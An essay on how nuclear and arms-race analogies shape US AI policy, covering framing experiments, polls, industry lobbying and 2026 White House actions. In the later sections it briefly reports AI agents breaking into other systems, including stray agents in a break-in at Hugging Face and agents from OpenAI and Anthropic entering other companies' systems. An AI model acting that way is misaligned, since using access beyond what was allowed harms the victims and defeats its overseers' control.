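Before the first bomb test in 1945, Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project, supposedly would have accepted no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues hold up this limit as a standard.

The figure comes from the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly* in 1959, fourteen years after the test. In Buck's account, the physicists calculated a chance slightly below the limit and went ahead. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, rejected this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976, saying that the calculations had shown ignition to be impossible, not merely unlikely. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how the Manhattan Project made its decisions, though a government could still choose it as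 a standard for AI.

The limit would be hard to apply. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, which meets the limit, but the AI experts' estimate was 200 times higher. People are also poor at judging such small chances. When the Institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of about a million. The physicists of 1945 could calculate how much energy burning air would lose, but no comparable equations exist for whether an AI system will stay under control.

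Even a good calculation may not justify such confidence, because the chance that it contains a mistake, as the calculation for the 1954 hydrogen bomb test did, can easily exceed three in a million.

Compton's supposed limit also covered only the test itself, not the later use of nuclear weapons. The superforecasters estimated a 740-in-a-million chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, about 250 times that limit. A developer that applied the limit only to switching on an AI system would similarly leave out the risk from what people later did with it.

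## How race and nuclear comparisons change judgement and policy

Expert estimates of AI risk differ so widely that the comparison a person starts from may influence which estimate they find reasonable. Someone who thinks of AI as the next atomic bomb might favour a crash programme to build it first, or a treaty to control it. Researchers have tested how arguments about a race affect people's opinions, but it is much harder to find out whether those arguments have changed what governments do.

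### An experiment on arms-race arguments

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 report, describes an experiment within the survey.

All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. A control group read nothing more, while three other groups each read a short news article. One article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior national security official. The other two warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war; one quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

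Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

| Article | Effect on support for military AI | Effect on support for cooperation |
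|---|---|---|
| Stay ahead of China | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Danger of war, quoting Musk | Agreement fell by 27% | No clear effect |
| Danger of war, quoting Hawking | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The only clear effect came from the Musk article, which warned about the race rather than calling for winning it. This fits the idea from the race models that describing AI as a shared danger should lower enmity. But the Hawking article gave much the same warning and had no clear effect. Even if none of the articles had a real effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one statistically significant result by the usual test, assuming the six results were independent. The Musk result therefore needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

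The experiment also could not measure the effect of first hearing about a race, because even the control group had read that one was beginning. The nationalist article may have had little effect because the introduction had already made the article's main point.

Many participants saw no conflict between cooperating with China and investing more in military AI. Of those who wanted cooperation, 29% also wanted more investment. People who had read the Musk article were more likely to treat the two as alternatives, so the article may have worked partly by pointing out a trade-off they had not considered.

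### Tests on legislators and other groups

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes a later experiment with policymakers. Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly chose whether each email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank. The stories and expert information emphasised either technological competition or ethics. The Schiffs then recorded who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar.

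Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the background emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. The competition emails did no better than the ethics emails. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about growing competition with China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Rivalry with China was evidently not the only way to get a legislator's attention. But a click shows interest rather than agreement, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when AI was a less familiar political issue.

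Other research, unrelated to China, suggests that framing can affect opinions about regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how 2,142 Americans responded to messages about AI's environmental effects. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* tested something closer to the race framing. About half of its participants imagined being a US president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough, and this may have made them think cooperation more likely. The test had only 42 participants, all from one online community, so it can do little more than suggest a hypothesis for a larger study.

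None of these experiments tested the nuclear comparison. Researchers could test it by giving all participants the same facts about an AI system, comparing the system to a nuclear weapon for half of them and to electricity for the other half, and then asking both groups how likely harm is and which policies they support.

### The psychology of analogy

Older research on foreign policy gives some reason to expect these comparisons to affect judgement. In experiments published in 1981, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked students how the United States should respond to an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democracy. Some students read a version that recalled the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in "Winston Churchill Hall". Others read a version that recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in "Dean Rusk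 Hall", named after the secretary of state during that war. These details were irrelevant to the decision, but students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention.

A phrase such as "Manhattan Project" could work in a similar way. It recalls a wartime race that the United States won against an evil enemy, and might make a crash programme seem sensible to people who have never considered whether developing AI resembles building a bomb.

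But Gilovich's students spent a short time on an invented crisis, whereas officials and AI experts can study a comparison for years. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) is more relevant to them. Khong used documents and interviews to study American decisions about Vietnam in 1965, and concluded that experienced officials relied on analogies in private as well as in speeches. They inferred from the Korean War that intervention could succeed, but also that attacking North Vietnam too heavily could bring in China. In Khong's view, this helps explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation over withdrawal or a much heavier attack. George Ball, a senior official who opposed escalation, compared the situation to France's defeat in Vietnam but failed to persuade his colleagues.

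Khong's case is persuasive because the Korean analogy fits the particular option Johnson chose. Still, it is hard to rule out that officials favoured the analogy because they already favoured the policy.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI experts. They know far more about AI than Gilovich's students knew about the crisis, but they may know little about nuclear history. They also see the rivalry differently from the public. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine-learning researchers rated the importance of reducing risks from US-China competition at 1.77 out of 3, compared with 2.52 among the American public. The wording may partly explain this gap, because it asked about careful management by companies and governments. Researchers might have thought the risks were real but doubted that such management would help. Either way, the lower rating does not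 show that experts are unaffected by framing.

The writers Hatz reviewed chose to use nuclear history, so their work can't show whether using it changed their minds. An expert who already fears catastrophe may pick the nuclear comparison because it expresses that fear.

The comparison could also make people less worried. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that people who turn to history in uncertain times usually find a reassuring story. The nuclear arms race, for instance, is a story about a danger that governments managed. *Analysis of key AI analogies* compares seven analogies and warns that relying too heavily on any one can lead to blind spots and overconfidence. Using several comparisons is sensible, but it won't help much if people pick only those that support the same conclusion.

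### What Americans think about the race

Recent polls show how many Americans care about leading in AI, but they can't show whether race rhetoric is the reason, because the pollsters did not randomly vary what people had heard. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is framed. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked about American leadership on its own. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) made voters choose between leadership and stricter rules. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), asked about slowing AI development.

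| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave at least 6, and 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it that the US leads? | 43% extremely or very, 22% not too or not at all |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, or keeping the lead over China? | A majority chose stricter rules |
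| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Would it be good to slow AI development? | 55% said yes |

Most Americans would like their country to lead in AI, but many would accept a smaller lead, or none, in return for safety. A politician who cites only the first two polls can make the race seem more popular than it is. Poll sponsors can also have an interest in the result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll commissioned by a coalition of creative organisations that want protection from AI companies.

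RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI thought American leadership mattered more, but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. It infers that this worry comes from people's general view of China rather than their knowledge of AI. If so, race rhetoric may appeal to an existing attitude more than it creates a new one.

Many Americans also seem to be wrong about who is ahead. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Tests of the leading models put American companies several months ahead. The missile gap was also an overestimate of a rival's strength, but by government analysts rather than the public.

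The public in both China and the United States may be more willing to accept AI rules than the race comparison implies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, but this correlation does not show that describing AI as dangerous would increase support for regulation.

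### From the extinction statement to "Manhattan Project 2"

The 2023 statement listed extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and the natural conclusion was that countries should work together against a shared danger.

American officials soon used nuclear history for the opposite purpose. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that in 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to win the race to advanced AI. In February 2025, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" during a visit to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which began as a site of the original project. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes an Energy Department post that called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised in capital letters that the United States would win.

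The "Manhattan Project" label can describe very different policies. In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI and federal data for scientific research, and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. That programme is very different from a secret effort to build a superintelligence first. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons were to attract talent and fund research steadily, and that China has learned them better than the United States. A reader might support more money for universities on these grounds without wanting a race.

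### Who uses the race argument

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fear of losing to China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

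The following year Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause the country to fall behind its Chinese competitors. Companies selling to the armed forces made similar arguments for military AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* finds that since the mid-2010s people with a stake in the industry have used the idea of an arms race mainly to resist regulation.

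Transformer's history shows that people have also invoked the race for policies that contradict one another.

| Policy | Some of its supporters | Race argument |
|---|---|---|
| Tight limits on chip exports | The Biden administration and Anthropic's Dario Amodei | China cannot win without advanced chips |
| Looser limits | NVIDIA and Trump adviser David Sacks | America wins if the world runs on its technology |
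| Less regulation | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and a group that Meta funds | Safety rules would let China take the lead |
| More military AI | Palantir and Scale AI | The country that brings AI into warfare fastest will win |

Members of both parties in Congress also describe AI as a race when they argue for controls on chips. According to ArcaMax, the Democrat Gregory Meeks accused the Trump administration of "ceding our advantages in the AI race", while the Republican Brian Mast described a bill to track chips as a way of "winning the AI arms race".

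Belief in the race therefore can't determine policy on its own, but it may affect which arguments politicians take seriously, because a proposal that appears to help China is hard to defend. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

That is an exaggeration. In 2025 Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to win the race. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could create a false sense of security. We can't tell from this how much the warnings about China influenced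 him.

Money may also explain what politicians do. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. Politicians the fund helped might have opposed regulation without believing in the race.

Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for work at RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two organisations that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's thinking on China. The article criticises that thinking, so the connection does not seem to have softened its coverage.

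### Whether regulation means losing

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks whether removing safety rules would help one of them win. Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the idea that it would: that a lead will last, that regulation substantially slows innovation, and that faster innovation makes the country safer overall.

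Abiri disputes the first assumption, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The American lead has since grown with Mythos and shrunk again with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lead of a few months doesn't seem worth permanently weaker safety rules, unless automated AI research makes the lead last.

On the second point, Abiri argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research on this is about environmental regulation, so it may not apply to AI, but China offers a more direct comparison. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, reports that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for the past four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time. Developers there must test a model with thousands of politically or socially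 sensitive questions before its public release, and it must answer at least 90% of them "correctly".

Those tests slowed companies down at first, and some waited months for approval. Sheehan attributes more of China's success to researchers, money and computing power, and does not claim that regulation caused it. China might have caught up faster without the rules, but its experience is strong evidence that a country can regulate AI and remain competitive.

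A government's framing of AI can be a poor guide to its policies. An article for the Lowy Institute argues that treating AI as a source of risk led to laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and contrasts this with China's 2017 plan, which was about becoming a world leader in AI. Yet China went on to issue more than half a dozen binding AI regulations.

Abiri's third argument, the most relevant to misuse, is that a country that races ahead without checking DNA orders or testing dangerous models may develop the tools that terrorists later use against it. This is plausible, but it supports particular safeguards more than regulation in general, since a rule on copyright or product labels would do nothing to stop a bioweapon.

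### The case that the rivalry is real

A government can take the threat from China's use of AI seriously without believing in a race to superintelligence. Critics of race rhetoric can obscure this by making it sound as if American companies invented the whole contest. Mark Kennedy, who directs an institute on strategic competition, argues in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* (2025) that Chinese law forces companies to share sensitive data with the state, and that close ties between China's civilian industry and its armed forces are fuelling an AI-powered military build-up. A Chinese state-sponsored group has also used Claude for espionage.

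The stronger claim, that China is racing to build AGI, has less support. Transformer notes that China's most comprehensive AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The country's latest five-year plan says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not moved to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a serious national AGI project would require.

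Published plans are limited evidence of a government's aims, since it would not advertise a secret weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons while expanding its own biological weapons programme. The absence of a concentrated computing effort is better evidence, because such an effort would be hard to hide. But some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and Moonshot's success shows they can stay close to the American leaders with much less money. Even if American officials are wrong about the Chinese government's aims, they could be right that Chinese companies might develop AGI soon after American ones.

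Believing there is a race could also help cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a sense in both Washington and Beijing that technology competition is becoming zero-sum, although neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would mean.

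In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing accepts that China and the United States will compete, but thinks the language of a race rewards speed, makes sharing safety information politically difficult, and encourages each government to interpret the other's precautions as hostile. Xiao's most specific worry is that officials could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. The break-in at Hugging Face, which looked like the work of an unknown criminal until OpenAI came forward, makes that worry realistic. If the stray agents had been Chinese and the victim a US government agency, five days of uncertainty could have been dangerous.

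Xiao therefore proposes modest steps, such as exchanges on how to test AI for safety, joint exercises and a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. These steps wouldn't require either country to give up its technology, so even someone who believes the two are in a race could support them.

A little evidence suggests that American rhetoric weakens the position of people in China who want more caution. Sacks told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, soon after the White House published an AI plan whose first line says the country is in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The remark describes how American rhetoric could change Chinese policy, but a single remark can't show that it did.

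### A cancelled signing

The clearest recent case of a race argument affecting a decision came in May 2026. President Trump was due to sign an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of powerful models before their release. According to Lawfare, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Trump explained that he disliked parts of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to endanger that lead.

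Other explanations for the postponement are possible. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said several invited chief executives could not attend. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) attributes the decision to lobbying. These accounts can all be partly true, since the lobbyists may have talked about China and the president may have agreed with them for other reasons.

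The race argument appears to have had a limited effect. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Sheehan describes it as a slightly reduced version that gives the government thirty days to test a model instead of ninety. If concern about China caused the change, it cut the testing period by two-thirds but did not stop the policy.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The Straits Times reports that the companies also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary,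 though it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. These pressures explain the timing better than any change in how people described AI. The accord's leniency also has several explanations. Trump regards American dominance in AI as part of his legacy, and the industry gives his movement a lot of money, including $25 million that Brockman and his wife gave in 2025 to a fund aligned with the president.

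Trump's language on AI changed repeatedly that autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

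Throughout these changes, the administration continued to rely on voluntary commitments from companies. In December it announced that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Federal policy changed much less than the president's choice of words would have suggested.

Daniel Schiff's statistical study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tests whether changes in what the public says about AI tend to come before changes in what federal policymakers say. The public seemed to lead policymakers' attention to AI in general, but it had no special influence on their attention to ethics, which rose only after the public discussed AI's economic side. The study covers only what politicians say, and the autumn of 2026 shows that this can be only loosely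 connected to what they do.

### What the nuclear comparison gets right

Gibbons published her critique on the day of the accord. She thinks the nuclear comparison has prevailed over more than fifty others, but writers have neglected three parts of it: who makes the decisions, how each technology is kept safe, and the Manhattan Project framing.

She finds the comparison useful on the first of these. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit that power. The head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually contribute to harming millions of people. In both cases, one person's judgement matters too much. The accord addresses this by providing for independent board oversight, but it is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the result can still leave.

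Releasing a model differs from launching a nuclear weapon because the release does harm only later, when other people misuse the model. Gibbons cites two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world like releasing a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. A rule requiring a second person to approve each release would be less useful than a similar rule for nuclear launches, because nobody can be sure at the time what users will do with the model. Tests before release and monitoring afterwards would still be necessary.

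Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race makes that time harder to get. In a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), two nuclear policy specialists argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was for nuclear weapons. Domestic rules don't need Beijing's agreement, but they are the rules that opponents most often attack by warning about China.
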